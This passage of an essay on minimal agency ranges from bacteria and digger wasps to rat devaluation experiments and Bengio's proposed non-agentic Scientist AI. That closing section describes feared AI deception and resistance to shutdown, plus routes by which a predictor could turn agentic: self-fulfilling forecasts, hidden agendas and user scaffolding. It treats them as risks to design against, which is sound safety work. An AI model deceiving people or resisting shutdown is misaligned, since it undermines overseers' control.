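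The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease shows why a third condition is needed. Her body supplies the energy and drives the movement, but the tremor is not something she does. Powering a movement, which the bird shows is unnecessary for agency, is therefore not sufficient either. The tremor has no norm by which it could succeed or fail. Barandiaran and colleagues call this requirement the normativity condition, and they insist that the norm must come from the system rather than from an observer. They contrast the tremor with a kitten whose mother warms it. The warming satisfies a norm of the kitten's, since the kitten must stay warm to live, but the mother is acting rather than the kitten.

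Their full definition describes a kind of organisation that would meet all three conditions. A system is an agent, for a particular interaction with its environment, if and only if:

1. It is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would tend to run down in isolation. The network also depends on conditions that in turn depend on the environment.
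2. It changes the constraints on that interaction, and the change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the system.

### How a cell could have norms

The first clause is meant to explain where norms come from. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) illustrates this with a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell. Substance A turns into B and some waste. B turns into C and a molecule of membrane. C combines with food to make two molecules of A, and the cycle repeats. B has to produce membrane fast enough to replace what decays. The membrane has to let food in fast enough to keep the cycle going, but slowly enough that the cell doesn't burst. These requirements make some reaction rates right and others wrong without anyone having to choose them.

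A tornado also sustains itself for a while, but it can do nothing to survive when the weather changes, so Barandiaran does not consider it a full agent. A bacterium can swim to where there is more food. He therefore thinks we need to treat bacteria as agents, although they are far from having genuine intentions.

He also borrows a test from the philosopher Denis Walsh. If we hold a system's goal constant and vary its circumstances, a goal-directed system will change how it pursues that goal. A bacterium passes because it will take a different path if we move the sugar, but a target-seeking torpedo passes too. We can use the test to show that a system is directed at something, but we need the appeal to self-maintenance to explain why the goal is the system's own.

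Self-maintenance may not be enough for action either. When nerves make Davidson's climber let go of the rope, he escapes a danger to his life. His body has changed its interaction with the environment in a way that helps keep him alive, so he seems to satisfy the definition, yet he did not let go on purpose or even act. Barandiaran and colleagues do say that an agent regulates its interactions to satisfy a norm, which suggests that a lucky benefit shouldn't count. But the second clause mentions only the benefit, so the definition still needs a way to exclude deviant causes.

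### Does *E. coli* qualify?

Of the examples Barandiaran and colleagues list, only a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism meets all three conditions. Adler's experiments seemed to show that *E. coli* works differently. In the view that became standard after his work, its metabolism builds the receptors and flagella but does not influence how it swims from moment to moment.

That is a problem because they also hold that an agent must regulate its behaviour as a whole, which excludes regulation by a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the system. On the standard picture, *E. coli* seems to be regulated in much this way. They leave open what to say about reflexes, which raise the same difficulty. On a strict reading, then, one of the best-studied examples of simple adaptive behaviour might not count as agency.

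Adler's mutants are another problem for the definition, because swimming towards galactose does nothing to maintain them and so fails the second clause. Since the definition applies to one interaction at a time, a mutant would be an agent when it swims towards glucose but not when it swims towards galactose, even though it swims in the same way. This result also fits poorly with the idea that agents can fail by their own norms. The definition could instead require only that such behaviour usually helps to maintain the system, or did so in the past, but a norm based on the past would lose the theory's attraction, which was that norms come from the system's present organisation.

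Later evidence makes the first problem less serious. Egbert and colleagues report that another group found *E. coli* swimming towards glycerol at concentrations similar to those at which Adler had found no attraction. The bacterium's movement towards oxygen also depends on its metabolism. *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, a modelling paper from 2013, also notes evidence that both kinds of mechanism may be at work in *E. coli*. If so, *E. coli* meets the strict requirement in some of its behaviour.

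There is a real difference between a cell whose movements depend on how well it is doing and one that has a sensor connected to a motor, though it may seem strange that whether a bacterium acts should depend on how it responds to glycerol. If this difference doesn't matter for agency, we need an account of agency that doesn't rely on it.

### Agency or biological function?

The philosopher Tyler Burge offered such an account in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009). He argues that agency is more basic than perception, and that an organism can act without representing anything. The behaviour must belong to the whole organism, rather than just to one of its parts, and must serve the organism's needs or functions. He calls this primitive agency. One of his examples is a paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface in coordination.

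By this standard, *E. coli* is a good candidate too. The whole cell swims, and swimming usually gets it something it needs. It doesn't matter whether its metabolism controls the flagella directly. Adler's mutants are also less of a problem, since behaviour can have a function that it fails to fulfil on a particular occasion. But it is hard to say when behaviour belongs to the whole organism, especially if a few receptors and motors produce it.

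Someone could accept all these facts and still deny that the bacterium acts. On this view, talk of its goals merely describes a biological function in mental terms. A heart's function is to pump blood, and it can do this well or badly, but it isn't trying to pump. Similarly, *E. coli* has receptors and flagella whose function is to bring it to food. Once we have explained how they work and why they evolved, it is unclear what we add by saying that the bacterium has a goal.

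This view has some support in the debate about desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kim Sterelny has argued that drives, which need not represent anything, can sometimes explain behaviour as well as desires do. This is a good reason not to say that a bacterium wants sugar. But neither Burge nor Barandiaran and colleagues say that it does, so the remaining dispute is about whether acting requires a mind.

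Barandiaran answers a more radical critic, who says that only physical interactions exist and that agency is a convenient shorthand. He compares a cell to a sieve. To predict which particles of flour will pass through, we need to know the size of the holes, not the path of each particle. Similarly, to explain what a cell does, we need to know how it is organised. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that only the particles matter, but not to the critic who compares the bacterium to a heart, because a sieve has no goals and explanations in terms of function also refer to organisation.

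A better reply is that a heart serves the animal it belongs to, while a bacterium swims for its own benefit, because its survival depends on how it moves. This gives us a reason to attribute the goal to the bacterium that we don't have for the heart or the thermostat.

However, the sleeper also benefits when her body keeps her temperature steady. Sweating changes how she exchanges heat with her surroundings and helps to keep her alive, so it seems to satisfy the definition in *Defining Agency*. Barandiaran and colleagues would probably accept this, since they cite a cell pumping ions through its membrane as a simple case of the same kind of regulation. Minimal agency therefore includes some processes that we would contrast with a person's actions. It may be a real and interesting property without being a simpler version of what she does when she hails a taxi.

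### Could a robot be a minimal agent?

Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is sufficient for agency, at least in conditions that require the organism to regulate its interactions, but not necessary. The processes in the network could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. A habit might sustain itself if it grew stronger with practice and faded without it. They suggest using robots to explore this kind of self-maintenance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless reads their 2009 definition as requiring metabolism, which would rule out every robot. This is a natural reading, because nearly all the detailed examples are living things.

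They do exclude systems that satisfy only norms imposed from outside, such as a program that optimises a function someone else has chosen. Most robots also fail the first clause. A robot can sit in a cupboard and remain the same robot because its parts hold together without doing anything, whereas a cell has to keep rebuilding itself.

A robot that drives to a charger whenever its battery runs low is a harder case. Its motors need current from the battery, the battery needs charging, and charging depends on the motors getting the robot to the charger. Each of these processes would run down without another. When the robot turns towards the charger, it changes its interaction with the environment in a way that keeps the processes going. If we count processes rather than parts, this robot seems to satisfy the definition, although it is not much more sophisticated than a thermostat.

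Barandiaran would probably object that people designed the robot and have to keep it in working order, which he gives as a reason not to start from robots when explaining agency. But the robot's origins can't disqualify it, because the 2009 paper allows that agents may depend heavily on other agents for their development. Nor can its need for help, since a kitten would die without its mother and still counts as an individual. The more important difference is that a kitten's body continually makes and repairs itself, while the robot maintains only its supply of power. The definition requires an agent to help maintain "some of the processes" that constitute it, without specifying how many or which. A stricter version could exclude the charging robot, but a robot that also made and replaced its own parts might still qualify.

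## A digger wasp and a lever-pressing rat: complex behaviour and acting for a result

A bacterium's runs and tumbles are so simple that few people would suppose it understands why it swims. It is easier to suppose that an animal understands what it is doing when its behaviour is longer and more orderly. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* digs a burrow, finds a cricket and stings it, which paralyses the cricket without killing it. She drags it into the burrow, lays her eggs beside it, closes the entrance and flies away for good. The grubs have fresh food when they hatch, so it looks as if she has thought about what they will need.

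The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold an old observation about this wasp in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963). Before she takes the cricket in, she leaves it on the threshold and goes inside alone, as if to check that all is well. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in to check again. According to Wooldridge, an observer once did this to a wasp forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

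In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traces how the anecdote spread. Wooldridge compared the wasp's behaviour to subroutines in a computer's permanent memory, and hoped to explain the human brain in the same way. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical and unknowing. Dennett quoted Wooldridge's passage several times from 1973 onwards. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he used Hofstadter's word to describe a common fear about free will, that we might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

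The story combines a conceptual claim with a factual one. The conceptual claim is that a creature can behave in an elaborate and useful way without any grasp of what the behaviour is for, so complex behaviour is not sufficient for understanding. The factual claim, that *Sphex* wasps are such creatures, is much more doubtful.

### What the wasps did

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published the original observation in 1879. He did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and she went back into the burrow alone every time. The other wasps he tested in her colony were just as persistent. But when he tried another colony of the same species some distance away, the wasps went in alone two or three times and then dragged the cricket straight in. The next day, in a different place, he found persistent wasps again. He decided that the persistent ones were the normal case, which suited his belief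 that God had given each species fixed instincts. Keijzer notes that Fabre did not explain this decision.

George and Elizabeth Peckham, two American entomologists, saw variation in nearly everything that solitary wasps did. They tried Fabre's experiment on one wasp of an American species that hunts grasshoppers. On the first and second days, she took the grasshopper back to the entrance four times before dragging it in. On the last day, she took it back seven times first. *The Science of Life* (1931), which was probably Wooldridge's source, reports the Peckhams' result directly after Fabre's. Wooldridge left out both the Peckhams' result and Fabre's name, which made the story hard for his readers to check.

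Later biologists also got mixed results. In 1941, Gerard Baerends reported that wasps of a related species, which hunts caterpillars, went back in as many as twenty times before they changed their behaviour. Walter Teschner confirmed this figure in 1959, but found that wasps of another species gave up after three or four visits. He also noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round, so that they come out head first and can grab the caterpillar. This gives them a reason to go in even if they have just checked the burrow. One of his wasps had dug her burrow on a steep slope, and her caterpillar slid away six times, though he had not moved it. On the seventh try, she gripped it by the middle, held it in place with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in.

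Jane Brockmann's 1985 study is the most systematic. She tested 31 wasps and moved each one's prey to up to 15 positions, between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance. Twelve wasps went back into the burrow alone all 15 times, ten stopped repeating the sequence, five gave up looking for their prey and four did not finish for other reasons. When Brockmann finally put the prey exactly where the wasp had left it, the wasp always pulled it in. She thought the repetition was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards.

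The popular story is therefore wrong about *Sphex* wasps in general, although many of Brockmann's wasps were very persistent. Neither result is much evidence of what a wasp understands. A wasp that drags the cricket in the fifth time may have stopped responding to a repeated stimulus. A wasp that keeps going into the burrow first may need to turn round, or may be checking for parasites that could have entered since her last visit. The test is poor because moving the cricket doesn't change what storing it would achieve, or how much that matters for the grubs.

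In a more informative experiment, Baerends and his wife studied wasps that looked after several nests at once and visited each one before bringing more food. The couple replaced some nests with plaster ones so that they could change the number of caterpillars inside. The wasps adjusted how much they brought after a visit, and the visit could still affect how much they brought the next day. This doesn't prove understanding, because a fixed rule such as "bring more if little is left" would produce the same behaviour.

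Keijzer suggests two reasons why people kept repeating the story anyway. One is that people can use it to deny that insects have minds, if they think minds are special, or to argue that human minds are mechanisms too. The other is that the story may owe some of its appeal to a habit of perception. Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson found in 2003 that moving shapes that normally look alive stop looking alive when the viewer controls them. If Keijzer is right, the story has the opposite effect to Heider and Simmel's film, because we stop seeing the wasp as an agent once the experimenter takes control. That would be a bad reason to deny that the wasp acts. Someone who keeps hiding a man's glasses can make him search for them repeatedly, but the man still acts each time he searches.

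The conceptual claim does not depend on wasps, since a player piano produces long, finely ordered behaviour without grasping anything about music. Someone who takes behavioural complexity as a sign of understanding could reply that the piano plays the same notes whatever happens around it, and that they meant behaviour that adapts to circumstances. To answer this reply, we need a case in which the behaviour is as flexible as anyone could ask for.

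### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block described such a case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), an imaginary machine that holds a typed conversation with a judge for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense, whatever the judge types. When the judge types a first remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the fourth. It continues like this until the hour is up.

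The machine could discuss chess, comfort someone whose dog has died and object when the judge contradicts himself, but it only matches strings of letters. Block concluded that it is no more intelligent than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the ability to reply sensibly, but the example also counts against treating complex behaviour as agency. If the machine types "I'd rather talk about something else", it has no preference about the topic and doesn't understand what a topic is.

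Nobody could build this machine. Suppose the judge chooses between only 1,000 remarks at each turn and makes 30 remarks in the hour. The list would have to cover 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block argues that this doesn't matter, because if intelligence were simply the ability to reply sensibly, anything with that ability would be intelligent, including a machine too big to exist.

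The size of the list does matter if we treat behaviour as evidence. Stuart Shieber has argued that a machine that passed a long enough test would have to be doing something cleverer than looking up replies, because the list of replies would not fit into the universe. This seems right, but it gives up the original claim, since we would be inferring something about the machine's inner workings from what we know about its storage as well as from what it types.

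Block also considers the complaint that he is prejudiced against machines that work differently from us. He replies that he objects only to this way of working, and that some other machine, or a Martian, might process information very differently from us and still be intelligent.

A more stubborn opponent could accept that the machine thinks and is an agent. Anyone who holds, as Dennett does, that having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in terms of them can hardly avoid this conclusion. The machine also seems to count as an agent under the test that Orseau and his colleagues proposed, because "it wants to give a sensible answer" is a very short description compared with the list. But here it is reasonable to trust the intuition that there is no agent, because it survives a full explanation of how the machine works and in fact comes from that explanation.

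Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also argue that behaviour is not enough. They point out that if we infer agency only from what a system does, behaviour has in effect become our definition of agency. They propose that an agent's rule for turning inputs into outputs must change as a result of what the agent has done. Block's machine fails this condition because its list never changes, but it would still appear to learn. If the judge mentions that his sister is called Ruth, the machine can ask after Ruth twenty minutes later, because the list has a separate continuation for every name. So we cannot tell from the conversation alone whether a system meets this condition.

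Block's example also suggests a better test. The machine succeeds because someone has worked out every answer in advance, so we learn more about an animal if we put it in a situation for which neither its training nor its evolutionary history is likely to have supplied a ready-made response.

### Spoiling a rat's reward

A rat that gets food by pressing a lever may be pressing in order to get the food. Or each reward may have strengthened its tendency to press when it sees the lever, in which case it could press without any thought of food. Both explanations predict that a rewarded rat will press more, so watching it press does not help us choose between them.

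Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to separate them, which psychologists call outcome devaluation. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them another kind that did not depend on pressing. The foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets (Perez and Dickinson, 2019, *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*). The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats feel ill after eating one of the foods, until they refused to eat it. This was the food they had worked for in the experimental group, and the free food in the control group. The experimenters then brought back the lever, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

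Rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than rats averse to the free food. Adams and Dickinson did the experiment twice, first giving the two foods on separate days and then alternating them within each session, and got the same result both times.

Each part of the design rules out another explanation. Illness might make a rat less active or put it off food in general, but the control rats had been ill too. The lever was absent during the illness, so the rats could not have learned to associate pressing with feeling sick. Pressing had to go unrewarded in the test because a rat that pressed and got a disgusting pellet could have learned during the test to press less. A later test, in which pressing produced food again, confirmed that the control and experimental groups had about equally strong aversions.

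The remaining explanation is that the rats had learned which food the lever produced and combined this with their new dislike of that food. They had never experienced a bad result from pressing. In *Actions and Habits*, Dickinson and Pérez express this as two criteria for goal-directed action. The animal must believe that the action causes the outcome, and it must desire the outcome. The rats responded when the food lost its value to them, whereas a bacterium with Adler's mutation keeps swimming towards galactose that it cannot use.

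### Two ways to control a lever press

Goal-directed control means choosing an action because of what it is expected to cause and how much that result is now valued. In the simplest case, an animal could use this rule:

*value of pressing = chance that a press produces a pellet × present value of a pellet*

Suppose one press in twenty produces a pellet, and a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat. Pressing is then worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If illness changes the value of a pellet to −10, the value of pressing immediately becomes −0.5, and the rat should stop even though the lever works as before.

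Habitual control means repeating an action because it was rewarded in similar situations before, without taking into account what its result is worth now. A rat under habitual control only has a tendency to press the lever when it sees it, and being ill somewhere else does not change that tendency. The tendency would weaken only after the rat pressed the lever and got some bad pellets. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats goal-directed control as a more demanding form of pursuing goals than habitual control, and notes that the contrast corresponds to that between model-based and model-free learning in AI.

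Real rats don't fit either description exactly, because after devaluation they press less but don't stop. Butterfill (2022), in *Lecture 02*, presents this as a puzzle, since devaluation shouldn't affect a rat that presses out of habit, and a rat that presses for the food should stop. He proposes that both kinds of process influence the same presses. Strictly speaking, then, "habitual" and "goal-directed" describe processes rather than actions, and a single action can result from both.

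The balance depends on how the rat earned its food. Before 1981, several researchers had tried and failed to show that devaluation affects lever pressing. Perez and Dickinson point out that these earlier studies all used interval schedules, on which the next pellet becomes available only after some time has passed. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of producing a pellet.

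The two schedules teach a rat different things about its own influence. Let *B* be the number of presses per minute and *Y* the number of pellets per minute. On a ratio schedule:

*Y = nB*

Here *n* is the chance that a press pays. If it is one in twenty, a rat that presses 5 times a minute gets a pellet every four minutes, and one that presses 50 times a minute gets ten times as many. A common formula for interval schedules is:

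*Y = B / (tB + a)*

where *t* is the average wait until a pellet becomes available and *a* depends on the conditions of the experiment. If both are 1, pressing 5 times a minute produces 0.83 pellets a minute and pressing 50 times produces 0.98. Ten times the work earns only about 18 per cent more food. Perez and Dickinson propose that animals learn what an action causes by noticing how closely the rate of reward follows the rate of action. On an interval schedule, there is little to notice.

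Rats on the two schedules also get different amounts of food. To control for this, in 1983 Dickinson and his colleagues matched pairs of rats so that each press was equally likely to produce food on both schedules, and later so that food arrived equally often. Only the rats on ratio schedules responded to devaluation. Having a choice also matters. In 2010, Kosaki and Dickinson found that rats on interval schedules did respond to devaluation if they had trained with two levers that produced different foods.

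### Does practice turn actions into habits?

In 1982, Adams reported that rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less after devaluation, while rats that had earned 500 carried on much as before. This became the standard evidence that repetition gradually moves behaviour from goal-directed to habitual control. The idea fits everyday experience, such as driving to the old address after work when you have moved house.

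The effect is well known but not fully reliable, even in rats. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) notes that some attempts to replicate it in animals have failed. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they had just had some alcohol, although individuals varied a lot.

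For a long time, the only comparable result in people came from a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues. They trained people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it. The study had just 31 participants.

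de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five experiments that tried to produce habits through practice, including two close replications of Tricomi's study.

| What people worked for | Participants | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
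| Winning coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Snacks, in New York | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses |
| Snacks, in Amsterdam | 51 | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 presses |

In the first experiment, people pressed a pedal to prevent a shock to one wrist or the other. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants that this wrist was safe. People made 74 per cent fewer responses to the signal for that wrist and only 2 per cent fewer to the other signal. The extra training made no significant difference. In the experiment with noises, people with 48 trials per signal differed somewhat from those with 4, but people with 96 did not, which is hard to explain if practice was creating a habit.

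The snack experiments are the most direct challenge to Tricomi's result. In New York, people with one day of training pressed 0.24 times a second less for the snack they had eaten too much of, and 0.42 times a second more for the other one. People with three days of training pressed 0.40 times a second less and 0.44 more. So the people with more practice were, if anything, slightly more sensitive to what they wanted. For the coins and both snack experiments, the data were about four times as probable if practice made no difference as if it did.

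De Wit and colleagues do not conclude that people don't form habits. Three days may be too short, since they cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days on average to form. Healthy adults in a quiet laboratory may also have strong habits but override them. Experiments give this idea some support, because people show habits when they have to respond very fast, but the same people respond according to their goals when they have more time.

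Two later attempts to replicate Tricomi's study also found no effect of practice, but the researchers drew a different conclusion. Most participants kept pressing for the devalued snack even after one day, and the researchers suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that further practice adds nothing. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) doubt this. Someone who is full may still be pursuing a goal the experimenters didn't have in mind, such as earning sweets for later or pressing a key because it is less boring than doing nothing.

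To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and devalued an outcome by making it cost participants money. Among 107 students, three days of training again had no more effect than one. This time most people stopped responding for the devalued outcome, and those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalysed data from the two earlier studies and found that people more often kept pressing if the snack had not really lost its appeal. This is fairly good evidence that many of the supposed habits were not habits.

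Psychologists can also test for goal-directed control by changing what an action causes without changing the value of the reward. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three experiments in which pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People with three days of practice reduced their pressing as much as people with less practice.

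### What a devaluation test can establish

A positive result in a devaluation test is more informative than a negative one. If a rat presses less because its food has become disgusting, and the controls are adequate, it must have connected pressing with that food in some way. If it presses as much as before, it may be pressing out of habit, but the devaluation may also have failed, or the rat may want something else.

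Even a real failure to adjust could come from either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, since both produce the same result in the test. This matters in psychiatry because people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often continue to respond for devalued outcomes. De Wit and colleagues think their results favour the explanation that these people have trouble using their goals to control what they do, over the more obvious one that they form habits too easily.

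A positive result also doesn't prove that a movement is an action. Davidson's climber would keep his grip if he stopped wanting to be rid of the man on his rope, or if he learned that letting go would not free him, because the thought of letting go would no longer unnerve him. His slip therefore depends on both his desire for the result and his belief that the movement would bring it about, yet he doesn't let go on purpose. The experiments show that an animal's beliefs and desires influence its behaviour. They don't show that this happens in the way action requires, although nervousness is unlikely to explain why a rat presses a lever hundreds of times.

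If we set deviant causes aside, the rat seems to meet the standard theory's requirements for intentional agency, at least in a simple form. It presses the lever because it wants the pellet and expects pressing to produce it, much as Larry went to the barber because he wanted a haircut. Dung thinks this conclusion is premature, because many philosophers also require these states to belong to the agent as a whole. Without that requirement, calculations in the brain that we can neither notice nor reflect on might count as our reasons. He proposes that a system is an intentional agent if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, but he leaves open whether these conditions are necessary.

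His worry about unconscious calculations is reasonable, but requiring reflection would exclude most animals and probably small children, who seem to act for reasons long before they can evaluate them. The rat can also act for a reason without being able to evaluate it. Reflection and endorsement fit better with self-governance.

### Are habits actions?

In a 2011 field study cited by Butterfill and also by de Wit and colleagues, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there even when it was stale, but did not do so in a meeting room. It seems wrong to say that this merely happened to them, as if someone had moved their arms. But on the standard theory, an action must be suitably connected to an intention, and these people may have had no intention to eat bad popcorn.

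Butterfill uses examples like this to challenge the theory. Its defenders could insist that there must have been an intention to eat, but he observes that they would need evidence for the intention apart from the fact that their theory requires it. They could also narrow the theory to intentional action, which he calls a hollow victory.

A better defence is that even if the moviegoer did not intend to eat a whole box of stale popcorn, she may have intended each time to reach into the box or put a piece in her mouth. Butterfill replies that the brain has separate representations for controlling movements like reaching and grasping, so each movement may not need its own intention. The moviegoer might also have been absorbed in the film and not thinking about her hand at all.

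He also suggests changing the theory slightly, so that an action is an event suitably connected to either a goal-directed or a habitual process. Eating the popcorn then counts as an action, but perhaps too much else does as well. In another study he cites, students who often went to their university's sports stadium raised their voices when they saw a picture of it, although the picture gave them no reason to speak more loudly. Raising their voices is less clearly an action. Frankfurt's idea of guidance might explain the difference. The moviegoer steers her hand to the box and would reach further if her neighbour moved it, whereas the students may not have been controlling their volume at all. This would not solve the earlier problem of when the person herself is doing the guiding.

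It seems too crude to say that an action must be a response to present reasons, because a purely habitual lever press would then be no more an action than a knee jerk. Butterfill argues in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that there are at least two kinds of purposive action, and that the usual contrast between mere responses and behaviour we can explain by reasons lumps reflexes together with learned responses. A knee jerks when a doctor taps it, whether or not this has ever benefited the person. A rat with a habit presses the lever because pressing has brought it food. Mutant bacteria swim towards galactose because doing so benefited their ancestors, but the rat acquired its habit through the results of its own behaviour. This is a good reason to attribute the pressing to the rat, even when it no longer wants the food.

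## An AI built to answer and not to act: intelligence and agency

A rat that presses a lever for food uses what it knows about its cage to get something it wants. In animals, knowing and wanting go together, since a creature that understood its surroundings but wanted nothing from them would soon starve. An engineer can at least try to separate them. If someone built a very intelligent machine that did not act, intelligence would not be sufficient for agency.

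*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for such a machine, called Scientist AI. It would explain and predict events without having goals of its own. Bengio and his colleagues fear that capable AI agents will deceive people or resist being switched off, because doing so helps with almost any goal.

### How Scientist AI would work

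The design has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. This probability is higher for theories that fit the data better and lower for longer theories, because each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability. The inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories.

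Suppose people in a town fall ill and two theories fit the data: a contaminated well, with probability 0.7, and bad meat, with probability 0.3. We ask whether the illness will stop within a week if the town closes the well. The probability that it will is 0.9 under the first theory and 0.1 under the second, so the system answers 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A system that adopted only the more likely theory would answer 0.9. Bengio and colleagues regard this kind of overconfidence as a danger in itself.

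Language models first learn to continue text that people wrote, and they can pick up those people's goals without anyone intending it. Scientist AI would instead treat each text as something to explain, so it could learn to predict what liars write without learning to lie. For example, if the owner of a well writes that the water is clean, the data would record only that the owner wrote this. The water may be clean, or the owner may be afraid of losing money.

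Bengio and colleagues think that agency has three "pillars", each of which comes in degrees: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge). Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only affordance would be to output probabilities. They believe that removing one pillar would be enough to prevent agency, but they also limit the system's affordances for added safety.

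They define preference very broadly. On their view, a program that sorts pictures as accurately as it can has no preference, but it acquires one if its designers make one kind of picture count double. Few people would say that such a program wants anything. The broad definition makes their aim more demanding, because they have to remove even biases that fall well short of desires.

### How a predictor could turn into an agent

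A system whose goal was accurate forecasts in the long run would have a reason to make the world more predictable. To avoid this, Scientist AI would learn only by fitting a fixed set of data, and would not be rewarded or penalised for anything that happened after it gave an answer. It would also start afresh with each question, so it could not carry a plan from one answer to the next.

Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If the system announces that a bank has a 95 per cent chance of failing this week, depositors may panic and the bank will probably fail. If it announces 5 per cent, they will stay calm and the bank will probably survive. Either forecast would look accurate, so a system that preferred one outcome could promote it by choosing the matching forecast. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

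They also consider whether one of the system's theories might contain a hidden agenda. They think the preference for short theories counts heavily against this, because even ten extra bits of instructions would divide a theory's starting probability by 1,024. But that argument assumes ideal reasoning, which a real neural network only approximates.

Finally, a user could deliberately turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what someone with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is possible and look to safeguards and regulation to prevent it.

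### The project in 2026

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from philanthropists, and the AI was still being built. The project's main theoretical result so far is in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). This paper places the intelligence in a Predictor. An Explainer helps the Predictor by suggesting statements to consider, such as the outline of a proof. Separate code, called the scaffold, decides what to do with the answers and can withhold those that seem too dangerous.

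The paper's central requirement is that training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never favours one version of the Predictor over another because of the effects of its answers. The requirement also applies to developers' choices. If a company tried several versions and kept the one whose answers had the best effects, it would be selecting for influence on the world, even if nobody had programmed a goal.

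Could training still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident? The paper proves a bound:

*chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R*

If all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate risks in many answers, in ways that fit together, and random errors rarely do that. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards such a pattern.

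The bound depends on these two expectations, which the paper supports with arguments rather than measurements. The paper also lists requirements, but no complete algorithm, for the step that separates what people claim from what is true. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or the safety of agents built around the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats Scientist AI as one component, to be combined with independent checks and operational controls.

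Nobody has yet shown that a very capable predictor without goals can exist. Such a predictor may be impossible if intelligence and agency are inseparable.

### A definition that joins intelligence to agency

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and concluded that what they have in common is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". If they are right, an intelligence without agency is a contradiction in terms. They turn the definition into a formula:

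*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E*

Here *π* is the agent, and *Υ(π)* is its intelligence. An environment *μ* responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward. *E* contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V(π, μ)* is the total reward the agent can expect in *μ*. *K(μ)* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes *μ*, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations.

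Two of their examples, slightly simplified, show how this works. In the first, the agent chooses "up" or "down" in each round and earns 2^(−k) in round *k* if its choice differs from the previous one. An agent that always alternates earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, or 1/2 in total. In the second, the agent starts at the foot of a playground slide. In round *k* it can rest, which earns 2^(−k−4), or climb, which earns nothing. In the round after a climb, it slides down and earns 2^(−k), where *k* is the round in which it slides. Always resting earns 1/16 in total, while climbing at every opportunity earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, or 1/3.

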